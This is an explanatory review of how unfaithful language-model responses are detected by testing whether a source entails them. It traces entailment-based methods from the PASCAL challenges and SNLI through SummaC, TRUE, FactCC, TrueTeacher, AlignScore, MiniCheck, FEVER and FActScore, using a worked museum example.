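# Detecting Unfaithful Language Model Responses by Testing Whether a Source Entails Them

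## What is a faithful response, and how does detecting one become an inference problem?

Large language models are often asked to work from a document, such as a news article that a user wants summarized or the help pages a company uses to answer customers' questions. The model should write only what the document supports. Models sometimes alter the document's content or add to it, and these passages read as fluently as the accurate ones. Researchers call such unsupported content "hallucination". A common way to detect it is to treat the task as an inference problem, in which a program takes the document as given and tests whether the model's text follows from it.

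The *source* is the document or collection of documents that should support the model's text (some papers call it the "grounding document" or "knowledge source"). The *prompt* is the user's question or instruction. The *response* is the model's text to be checked. A *detector* is any system that takes a source and a response, with or without the prompt, and returns a verdict or a score.

Suppose a source contains two sentences: "The museum opened in 1931. It is closed on Mondays." A visitor asks about the museum, and the model responds, "It opened in 1931. It is open on Mondays and has a café." The response makes three claims, where a *claim* is a single statement that a checker can test on its own. The source supports the opening date, contradicts the claim that the museum is open on Mondays, and contains nothing about a café.

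### Faithfulness and factual correctness

A response is *faithful* when the source supports everything it asserts. It is *factually correct* when everything it asserts is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* and treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. A claim can have one property without the other. If the museum opened in 1913 but the source misprints the year as 1931, the claim that it opened in 1931 is faithful but false. The café claim is unfaithful, though the museum may well have a café.

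*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes "is a fictional character and has no real address". A summarisation researcher would probably call this a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while someone who works on general question answering probably would not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues argue that every use of the word "hallucination" assumes a reference world and a policy for handling conflicts between sources of information. Judging faithfulness means treating the source as the reference world and letting no outside information overrule it.

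*TRUE* (2022), which compares detection methods on eleven datasets, adopts this narrow standard on the grounds that truth about the real world is subjective and depends on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. That seems overstated for a fact like a museum's opening date. A stronger, practical reason is that checking faithfulness requires only the response and its source, with no further research. However, a faithful response repeats any errors it takes from its source.

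Definitions of "faithfulness" vary. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term to mean that a response follows the user's instruction and does not contradict itself. Under this definition, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish has hallucinated if it answers "Paris" instead. Comparing the response with a source does not test for this kind of error, but it does catch another of the survey's examples, in which a summary places the Nile's origin in the mountain ranges of central Africa while the retrieved passage places it in the Great Lakes region.

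Unfaithful content can be divided further, using a distinction that goes back to work on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to read 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some by journalists and some by four summarisation systems. A summary counted as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article, though paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article were allowed. Maynez and colleagues then sorted the hallucinations by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, when the article described him only as a likely candidate. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the document lacks, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician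 whom the article calls Zac Goldsmith.

Ji and colleagues restate the division in terms of the logical relation between the two texts. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the source mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine without naming a country, a summary that places them in China contains an extrinsic one. These definitions do not quite match the earlier ones. Maynez and colleagues call the error about Khan intrinsic, but it looks extrinsic under the later wording, because nothing in the passages quoted from the BBC article rules out that he had once been mayor. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, still uses the later wording. In the museum example, the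 Monday opening is an intrinsic hallucination and the café is an extrinsic one.

Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of the summaries in the BBC study contained an extrinsic case, while 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. We can infer little about present models from those rates, because the systems were much weaker and had trained on journalists' sentences, 73% of which contained extrinsic material themselves. But the rates do show that a detector that looked only for contradictions could miss most of the unsupported content in a set of responses.

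### Natural language inference

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the *premise*, entails or contradicts another, the *hypothesis*. The premise is taken as given. If it neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the label is *neutral*.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the three labels plainly in their instructions to the crowd workers who wrote the 570,152 sentence pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

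"Definitely true" doesn't settle how much certainty entailment needs. The working definition comes from the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, competitions begun in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. The organisers' overview in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) defines entailment by what people would typically infer from the text. The later standard definition, given in the Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), is that a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would typically conclude that H is very probably true.

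This is looser than logical proof, where premises entail a conclusion only if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. The 2005 organisers discuss a text about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, paired with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. They concede that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died the following year, but they still label the pair as entailment because the inference is very probable.

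Background knowledge loosens the relation further. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558. To accept the claim, a reader must add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy. The challenge rules allow a hypothesis to depend on background knowledge, provided that the knowledge doesn't entail it without the text. In this respect textual entailment is stricter than logic, in which a necessary truth follows from any premise. Without this limit, a hallucination detector that had learned of the museum's café could pass the café claim, although the source gives no reason to believe it.

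Two further conventions carry over to checking responses. The text must entail the whole hypothesis, so "the museum opened in 1931 and has a café" fails even though the source supports half of it. Labeling a pair a contradiction also requires assuming that both texts concern the same thing. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" conflict only if there was one boat. They reduced the problem by tying both sentences in each pair to a single photograph. The problem does not arise when the source is two sentences about one museum, but it can when the source contains many documents, because one museum being closed on Mondays does not contradict another being open on Mondays.

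### The formal statement

Let K be the source, x the prompt and y the response. Write C(y, x) for the set of claims that y makes when a reader takes it in the light of x, and K ⊨ c for "K supports the claim c", with support in the loose sense of the entailment challenges. Then:

y is faithful to K, given x, if and only if K ⊨ c for every claim c in C(y, x).

The definition has to include the prompt because the prompt can change what a response asserts. For example, we can't test "It opened in 1931" until we know that "it" refers to the museum. Once a claim's meaning is settled, Rashkin and colleagues test it by asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to K, c", where K is the source and c is the claim.

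Under this definition, each claim becomes a separate NLI problem, with K as the premise and c as the hypothesis. Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) set up their detector this way in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, using each sentence of the response as one hypothesis. Other systems split the response into smaller units, and some test the whole response as a single hypothesis. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same notation in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, and they warn that the set of claims is an idealisation because no procedure is guaranteed to recover it from prose.

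For the museum, the three problems come out as follows.

| Claim | Relation to the source | NLI label | Type of hallucination | Two-way verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | K ⊨ c | Entailment | None | Supported |
| The museum is open on Mondays | K ⊨ not-c | Contradiction | Intrinsic | Unsupported |
| The museum has a café | Neither | Neutral | Extrinsic | Unsupported |

The right-hand column has only two values because faithfulness depends only on whether K supports each claim. Claims labeled contradiction or neutral both lack that support. Valjakka and colleagues note that lack of support is a strictly weaker condition than contradiction, since a consistent source never supports a claim it contradicts but can also fail to support claims it doesn't contradict. Lei and colleagues therefore merge the two labels and call both hallucination. One unsupported claim makes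 a whole response unfaithful, and the museum response has two.

Merging contradiction and neutral into one label predates its use on language models. The 2005 PASCAL challenge had only two labels, true and false. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, describes how the 2008 round introduced three labels, entailment, contradiction and unknown, the last being the challenge's word for neutral. One of its texts reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa. The hypothesis that it killed four boy scouts is "unknown", since some of the dead may have been adults. The organisers also rescored every three-way entry after merging contradiction and unknown into "no entailment". The best entry labelled 68.5% of the pairs correctly with three labels and 72.0% with two. The difference comes from pairs where the system correctly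 ruled out entailment but confused contradiction with unknown.

*TRUE* applied the same method to its fact-checking datasets, labeling claims "consistent" if the evidence supports them and "inconsistent" if the evidence refutes them or leaves them undecided. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a newer detector, observes that yes-or-no classification has since become the usual form of the task. This is a convention that NLI doesn't require. Liu and colleagues let a claim be true, false or unknown relative to the reference world, and count only false claims as hallucinations. If the two-sentence source is the whole reference world, their rule counts the claim about Monday opening as a hallucination, but not the claim about the café.

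An NLI model normally produces probabilities, so a yes-or-no answer also needs a cut-off. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, gives a typical formula:

P_entail(c) = P(entailment | premise = e, hypothesis = c)

Here e is the source passage closest in meaning to c. For their own NLI baseline, Valjakka and colleagues report a hallucination when the probability of entailment falls below 0.5. The result doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split between neutral and contradiction, so if the café claim gets 0.1 for entailment, it fails whether the other 0.9 is on neutral or on contradiction.

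Some detectors do not fit this framing because they consult no source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), another benchmark, describes two kinds. Sampling-based methods have the model answer the same prompt several times and measure how well the answers agree. Internal-state methods examine the probabilities the model assigned to its words or the activations inside its network.

The BBC study gave early evidence that entailment was the right relation to measure. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The probability that the article entailed the summary had a rank correlation of 0.431 with those judgements. The correlation was at most 0.197 for ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and 0.190 for BERTScore, which compares word meanings instead of exact words. A correlation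 of 0.431 is only moderate, and a system could score well on entailment by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. The classifier was also badly matched to the task, because it had learned NLI from pairs of single sentences and Maynez and colleagues gave it whole news articles as premises.

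## How were entailment models made to work on whole documents?

Other early attempts to detect hallucination with NLI had the same mismatch between training and task as the BBC study. The NLI models of the late 2010s learned from two large collections of sentence pairs. SNLI is the set of photograph captions that Bowman and colleagues gathered. MultiNLI (2018) has the same three labels but draws on several genres of writing. The best models came close to human accuracy on test pairs from these collections, so it seemed reasonable to hope that they would work on summaries without further training.

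### First attempts on summaries

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether an NLI model could pick the most faithful summary from several candidates. They first had crowd workers check three systems' summaries of 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles against the originals. The workers found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of the systems' summaries. One summary said Prince George was giving birth, when the article said he would soon be an older brother because the duchess was about to have her second child.

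A summarisation system can produce many candidate summaries of the same article. Falke and colleagues scored each candidate S, made up of sentences s₁ to sₙ, against the sentences d of the article D:

score(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max over d in D of N(d, sⱼ)

Here N(d, s) is the NLI model's probability that d entails s. The formula takes the maximum over article sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over summary sentences because each of them needs support.

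They tried this with five NLI models on 107 articles, each of which had at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Two of the NLI models raised this to 45.8% and 51.4%, and two lowered it slightly, to 39.3% and 38.3%. Only BERT, a new model that had first been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, helped much, though its choices were still incorrect for 28.0% of the articles.

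On a separate test set of 100 articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29% when the NLI model chose the summaries. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. The difference is too small to show that ranking by NLI does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. Falke and colleagues ran this test with ESIM, one of the two models that had given slight improvements, before they had their BERT model. The best-known negative result in this literature therefore comes from a model that was already out of date.

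Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, gave the model the whole article as premise and one summary sentence as hypothesis. They labelled 503 summary sentences themselves for the test. About 85% of these were faithful, so a detector that passed everything would have been right 85% of the time. To correct for this they used *balanced accuracy*:

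balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful responses passed + share of unfaithful responses caught)

A detector that passes everything or guesses scores 50%. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 51.5%, and one trained on FEVER, a collection of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia, scored 52.1%.

Later papers cite the 52% as the accuracy of ordinary NLI models on this task. This is a little unfair, because Kryściński and colleagues had removed every neutral example from both training sets, so their models were never trained on hypotheses that were merely unsupported. Two years later, another group got a higher but still poor 61.3% on the same test sentences with a newer model trained on MultiNLI, again with the whole article as premise.

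### Length and word overlap

One explanation is the length of the premise. A premise in SNLI is a single caption, while a news article runs to hundreds of words, and a reader may have to work out who a pronoun refers to or combine facts from different paragraphs. A survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, describes how Mishra and colleagues tried to fix this by converting question-answering datasets, which come with long passages, into NLI examples. A model trained on these examples became significantly better at checking summaries.

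However, length cannot explain the NLI models' errors in the ranking experiment, because there they only compared one sentence with another. Falke and colleagues examined such comparisons more closely using 373 article sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The best NLI model ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4% of cases, compared with 16.1% for crowd workers and 50% for random guessing.

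One of their examples suggests why. An article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after he died. An incorrect summary stated that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this an entailment probability of at least 96%. Almost every word of the summary appears in the article's sentence, and NLI models were known to rely on shared words to predict entailment. This is a particular problem for checking summaries because summarisers often wrongly join a subject from one part of a sentence to an object from another, producing a false statement made entirely of the article's words.

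Falke and colleagues also suspected the change of genre, since neither captions nor MultiNLI's texts read much like newspaper reports.

### SummaC and the matrix of sentence pairs

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, argued that NLI models can detect unfaithful summaries if they receive text in pieces of the size they trained on. They illustrate this with an article of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which has no support in the article. When an NLI model received the two texts whole, it returned a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary. They then split both texts into sentences and ran the model on all twelve pairs, which gave these entailment probabilities:

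| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Column maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

Each column's maximum is the strongest support that any one article sentence gives to that summary sentence. The last summary sentence is unsupported, and its maximum is only 0.04. The mean of the three maxima is 0.67, and it would be 0.985 without that sentence. The summary is judged faithful if its mean is above a cut-off, which Laban and colleagues chose for each dataset using separate examples. Because the mean lets two well-supported sentences make up for an unsupported one, other detectors combine the scores differently.

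Falke and colleagues had used the same calculation two years earlier, with poor results. The main change was the NLI model. On a benchmark of six datasets of news summaries, the procedure had a balanced accuracy of 56.9% with one of the older models from the ranking experiment, and 72.1% with a large pretrained model fine-tuned on MultiNLI and a newer dataset, VitaminC.

Laban and colleagues also built a trained variant that uses the whole column, because a maximum depends on a single number and one abnormally high value can let a bad sentence pass. The variant sorts the column's values into bins of equal width and counts the values in each. With five bins, the first column above (0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00) becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1]. The program multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results to score the summary sentence, then averages over the sentences as before. The actual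 system has 50 bins, so it has only about 50 weights to learn, and 10,000 training examples were enough. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on the benchmark, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method and 61.3% for an NLI model that received whole articles and whole summaries.

These results seem to confirm that the size of the pieces was the problem, but a further experiment in the same paper complicates that. Laban and colleagues varied how finely they split the two texts, using the untrained variant and two different NLI models. Balanced accuracy came out as follows:

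| Premise | Hypothesis | Model trained on MultiNLI | Model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole article | One sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two sentences | One sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| One sentence | Whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting the texts improved the model trained only on MultiNLI by about 14 points. The model also trained on VitaminC did just as well on whole texts.

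VitaminC's premises are short, with examples averaging about 28 words. The dataset pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit with claims, written by annotators, that one version supports and the other refutes. The two versions are nearly identical, so a model cannot get both labels right by counting shared words. This suggests that the overlap shortcut may have been a bigger obstacle than length. However, Laban and colleagues downloaded ready-made models that may have differed in other respects, so the evidence is only suggestive. They still recommended sentence pairs, since the trained variant did best with finely split texts.

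Barrantes, Herudek and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, had already found that harder training examples help. They applied the earlier ranking method using models trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a collection of examples that people wrote to fool existing NLI models, and reported significantly higher accuracy.

Splitting can also miss entailment that depends on more than one sentence. Suppose the museum's source is "The museum opened in 1931. It is closed on Mondays", and the response is "The museum, which opened in 1931, is closed on Mondays." The two source sentences together entail the response, but neither does alone, so every value in the column could be low. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem with summary sentences that fuse several source sentences.

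Once better NLI models were available, some researchers went back to whole documents. In *NLI to the Rescue*, Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya (2023) gave a model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI whole BBC articles and the one-sentence summaries from Maynez and colleagues' study. Its balanced accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 63.5% for the trained version of SummaC. Word overlap was still a problem. Badathala and colleagues read through the mistakes of a further-trained version and found that it tended to pass unfaithful summaries that shared most of their content with the article, such as one that named two competitors correctly and the third wrongly.

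### Checking by question and answer

The main alternative to NLI in these years was a family of methods that generate questions, including QAGS and FEQA, which both appeared in 2020. A program picks a phrase in the response and writes a question whose answer is that phrase. A question-answering model then answers the question from the source alone, and the program compares the two answers. For the museum, the program might pick "1931" and generate "When did the museum open?" The model finds the same answer in the source, so the claim passes. If the program picks "a café" and asks what the museum has, the model finds no answer in the source, and the score falls. The final score combines the results for all the questions.

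This approach shows which phrase failed, but it is slow because each response needs many questions and answers. When Laban and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics processor, two question-based systems handled 23 and 34 documents a minute, while SummaC handled about 430. Question-based systems can also use NLI. A later system, Q², uses an NLI model to compare the two answers, so it can accept "the early 1930s" in the response where the source has "1931".

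### TRUE's comparison across tasks

Almost all the evidence so far came from news summaries. *TRUE* brought together five datasets of summaries, three of dialogue, two of fact-checking and one of paraphrases, and tested 12 detection methods on them.

Its measure was *ROC AUC*, which avoids choosing a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more unfaithful responses but also wrongly flags more faithful ones. The ROC curve plots the share of unfaithful responses caught against the share of faithful ones wrongly flagged at every cut-off, and ROC AUC is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen faithful response above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

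An NLI model with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI and given the whole source as premise, had the highest average of any single method, 81.5. The untrained version of SummaC scored 81.4 and Q² scored 80.7. SummaC's trained version scored 80.0, losing the advantage it had shown on its own benchmark. CTC, which looks for unsupported content word by word, scored 79.4, and no other method scored above 72.2. These averages leave out the two fact-checking sets among the eleven datasets, because SummaC's NLI model had already trained on material from both.

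The NLI model with an ROC AUC of 81.5 was right about 74.7% of the time when its cut-off was tuned to each dataset. ROC AUC is not the percentage of verdicts that are right.

Model size evidently mattered, since a smaller version of the large NLI model scored 76.8. Reading the whole source with a very large model worked about as well as comparing sentence pairs with a much smaller one.

The leading methods did well on different datasets. The large NLI model scored 77.9 on the BBC summaries, compared with 68.7 for Q², while Q² scored 86.1 on one of the dialogue datasets, compared with 77.7 for the NLI model. Averaging the scores of the large NLI model, SummaC and Q² raised the result to 86.0. This worked because the three seldom failed together. In 85.2% of the cases where the average was right and at least one method was wrong, only one was wrong.

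The paraphrase dataset directly tests the overlap shortcut, because many of its unfaithful examples swap words around. In one, the source credits Tommy Lee with producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn with playing drums, and the paraphrase reverses the roles. Counting shared words scored 51.1 on this dataset, no better than chance, while the large NLI model scored 86.4, so the model was clearly doing more than matching words. In a dialogue dataset called BEGIN, the unfaithful responses happened to share few words with the source, and word counting beat the NLI model by 86.4 to 82.6. A high score on a dataset like that is weak evidence that a detector can reason.

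All three leading methods still got worse as sources grew beyond 200 tokens (roughly, words), including SummaC, which was designed to handle long documents. The large NLI model and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens. The summary datasets had sources averaging over 300 tokens, while no other dataset averaged more than 60, so some of the decline could come from the difference between checking summaries and checking short dialogue replies rather than from length.

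*TRUE* also reports a manual review of 180 examples that the leading methods got wrong. Many of the supposed mistakes were errors in the human labels. Of the 80 examples that all three methods missed, 35 were mislabeled, as were 27 of the 100 that one or two methods missed. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 were mislabeled. Even this lower rate limits how high a perfect detector could score on these datasets.

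Among the genuine failures, 21 of the 180 involved a small error in an otherwise accurate response. One source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word. The response called it a French word, and all three methods passed the response. Another source said that a French presidential candidate and his wife had answered police questions about claims that her work was fake, and the response turned this into a claim that she had worked illegally. Most of the questions Q² generated had the same answer in both texts, so its score stayed high. In 10 of the 62 dialogue responses, remarks such as "I've never heard of stamps" lowered the score even though they make no factual claim that a source could support.

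### Fitting the training data to the task

Researchers could also train a model on documents and summaries from the start, instead of adapting the input to the NLI model. This requires many labelled examples, and careful human labels are expensive, so much of the work since 2019 has gone into producing examples without human labelling.

Kryściński and colleagues used rules to generate training examples. Their program took a sentence from a CNN or *Daily Mail* article and made a faithful version by translating it into another language and back. To make an unfaithful version, it swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". For example, "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted", and a football coach's name became "Bordeaux". The program also repeated or deleted words at random to prepare the model for clumsy text. This produced 1,003,355 examples, about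 half of them unfaithful. A BERT model trained on them, called FactCC, scored 74.2% on the test where the NLI models had scored about 52%.

FactCC performed much worse on summaries from outside its own test set. On the SummaC benchmark, it scored 75.9% on the test set its makers had built but 57.6% on the BBC summaries. One likely reason is that the replacement names and numbers came from the same article, so nearly all the unfaithful examples were intrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues had found that most hallucinations in the BBC summaries were extrinsic. Kryściński and colleagues noted that most of FactCC's errors involved common-sense mistakes, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate with rules.

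In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) replaced the artificial errors with real ones made by summarisation models. They trained five models of different sizes and had each summarise the same articles. The smallest model made many more mistakes than the largest, which gave a good variety of errors. A language model with 540 billion parameters then labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not. This produced about 1.4 million examples. Experts checked 100 of them and agreed with 89 of the labels. Adding these examples to ANLI raised the 11-billion-parameter NLI model's average ROC AUC on the summary datasets in *TRUE* from 82.7 to 87.8. The model that supplied the labels, which is about 50 times larger, scored 84.9.

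Gekhman and colleagues also compared their data fairly with earlier kinds by training models on 100,000 examples of each, all based on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. They tested the models on summaries of similar articles and of BBC articles. Falsesum, in the table below, is a 2022 method that removes phrases from human-written summaries and has a model fill the gaps with something wrong.

| Training data | ROC AUC, CNN and *Daily Mail* | ROC AUC, BBC |
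|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI and FactCC's examples | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| ANLI and Falsesum's examples | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher's examples | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Training on the artificial errors improved results on familiar articles but worsened them on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the models had learned patterns specific to the program that made the errors. Some of the labels were also wrong. One Falsesum example replaced a sinkhole that had nearly swallowed a fire engine with "water" and was labelled unfaithful, even though the article describes the sinkhole as water-logged. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of fixing each problem separately. Relabelling Falsesum's examples with the large language model raised the average over all the summary datasets from 80.8 to 85.3. Using real model summaries, with labels deliberately made about as unreliable as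 Falsesum's, raised it to 85.5, so realistic errors and accurate labels helped by about the same amount.

AlignScore, released by Zha and colleagues in 2023, relied on existing human-labelled data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes training data from seven tasks, including NLI, fact-checking, question answering and paraphrase. Each example became a pair of texts with a label for how well the second agrees with the first. To check a response, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the response into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages these scores across the response. This is SummaC's calculation with much larger pieces of source, so evidence spread over neighbouring sentences usually stays together.

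AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that far fewer examples could produce better results if they targeted claims that contain several facts, each of which depends on more than one sentence of the source. In one example, the response states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The source is an interview in which the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. The response is therefore partly wrong, but no single sentence of the interview shows this.

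MiniCheck made such examples by having a language model break a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that a museum is older than a library, the sentences might give the year each opened. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and others that each leave out one sentence and so usually don't support it. A final check by GPT-4 removed any of these others that still supported the fact in some other way. The same claim therefore appears with nearly identical documents and opposite labels, much as in VitaminC.

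A companion method started from real documents so that not all the training texts would be artificial. GPT-4 summarised a passage in one sentence. The program then deleted the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported.

The two methods produced only 14,000 examples, so the team added 21,000 from ANLI. On a new 2024 benchmark that covered retrieved documents and dialogue as well as news, the best MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 70.4% for AlignScore. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much as the MiniCheck model. These figures are not comparable with SummaC's 74.4%, because the new benchmark used different datasets and a fixed cut-off for every detector instead of one tuned to each dataset.

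The clearest evidence that the new data helped comes from comparing the best MiniCheck model with one of the same type and size trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples and nothing else. The ANLI model scored 61.4%, 13 points lower. The new examples also improved AlignScore, from 70.4% to 72.7%. But *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document contains all the evidence for a claim, and its benchmark did not test whether a detector could combine evidence from several documents.

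## How is a response checked when the evidence must first be found?

The methods described so far test a response against a document, but often there is no such document. A chatbot may write a biography from memory, or a company may have thousands of help pages, of which only two are relevant to a particular answer. The source K is then a whole collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, which is too large for any NLI model to take as a single premise. For each claim c, detectors therefore search K for a small amount of evidence E, then use a model to test whether E entails c.

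A verdict that E entails c is more conclusive about K than a verdict that it does not. If E entails c, K normally supports c too, since E is part of K. But if E does not entail c, K may still support c in a passage the search missed.

### Retrieval followed by inference in FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that much of this work uses. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, wrote short claims from them, and altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. This produced 185,445 claims. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from then labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the decision.

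The baseline system works in the same order. It finds the five pages whose words best match the claim, giving rare words more weight, and picks the five best-matching sentences from those pages. It then joins the sentences into a premise and gives it to an NLI model with the claim as the hypothesis.

This last step is ordinary NLI with different labels, where "supported" means entailment, "refuted" means contradiction and "not enough info" means neutral. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to consider, without using their own knowledge, whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. The labels are not "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

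Retrieval complicates the neutral label. A claim is labeled "not enough info" when nothing in Wikipedia settles it, so it has no evidence passage, and the NLI model has no neutral premises to learn from. Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes, a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. The model trained on random sentences did better when the test supplied the evidence, with an accuracy of 88.0% against 80.8%. It did worse in the full system, because searches return sentences that are on topic but don't settle the claim, and the model misclassified these as support or refutation.

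The full system labelled 50.9% of the test claims correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. When it also had to return the right evidence, its score fell to 31.9%. Most of the loss came from the search. In development tests, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.3% of the claims that needed it, and the five selected sentences did so for 44.2%. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 failures and found that the search had returned no correct evidence in 58.3% of them, while the NLI model had misjudged suitable evidence in 13.8%. *TRUE* used an NLI version of FEVER that supplies the evidence, so its results don't cover the search, which is the hardest part of the task.

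### From single claims to long responses

FEVER's claims average about nine words each, but a chatbot's response can contain dozens of claims. The usual procedure for long responses has five steps, illustrated here with the earlier response about the museum: "It opened in 1931. It is open on Mondays and has a café."

1. Split the response into its three claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, here by replacing "it" with the museum's name.
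3. Search the collection for passages that bear on each claim.
4. Test whether those passages entail the claim.
5. Report the share of claims that have support. If the search finds only the two sentences of the original source, the share is one in three.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this procedure its best-known form. They call the claims "atomic facts". A response y with claims c₁ to cₙ gets the score

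f(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[K ⊨ cᵢ]

where 1[K ⊨ cᵢ] is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines. Min and colleagues wanted a unit smaller than the sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and freelancers checked every claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% in one by ChatGPT, and 71.5% in one by PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's average fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Each biography contained between 26 and 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check.

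To avoid that cost, Min and colleagues automated the checking. A retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" Without the passages, ChatGPT put InstructGPT's score at 82.1% instead of 42.5%. With them, its estimate was 47.6%.

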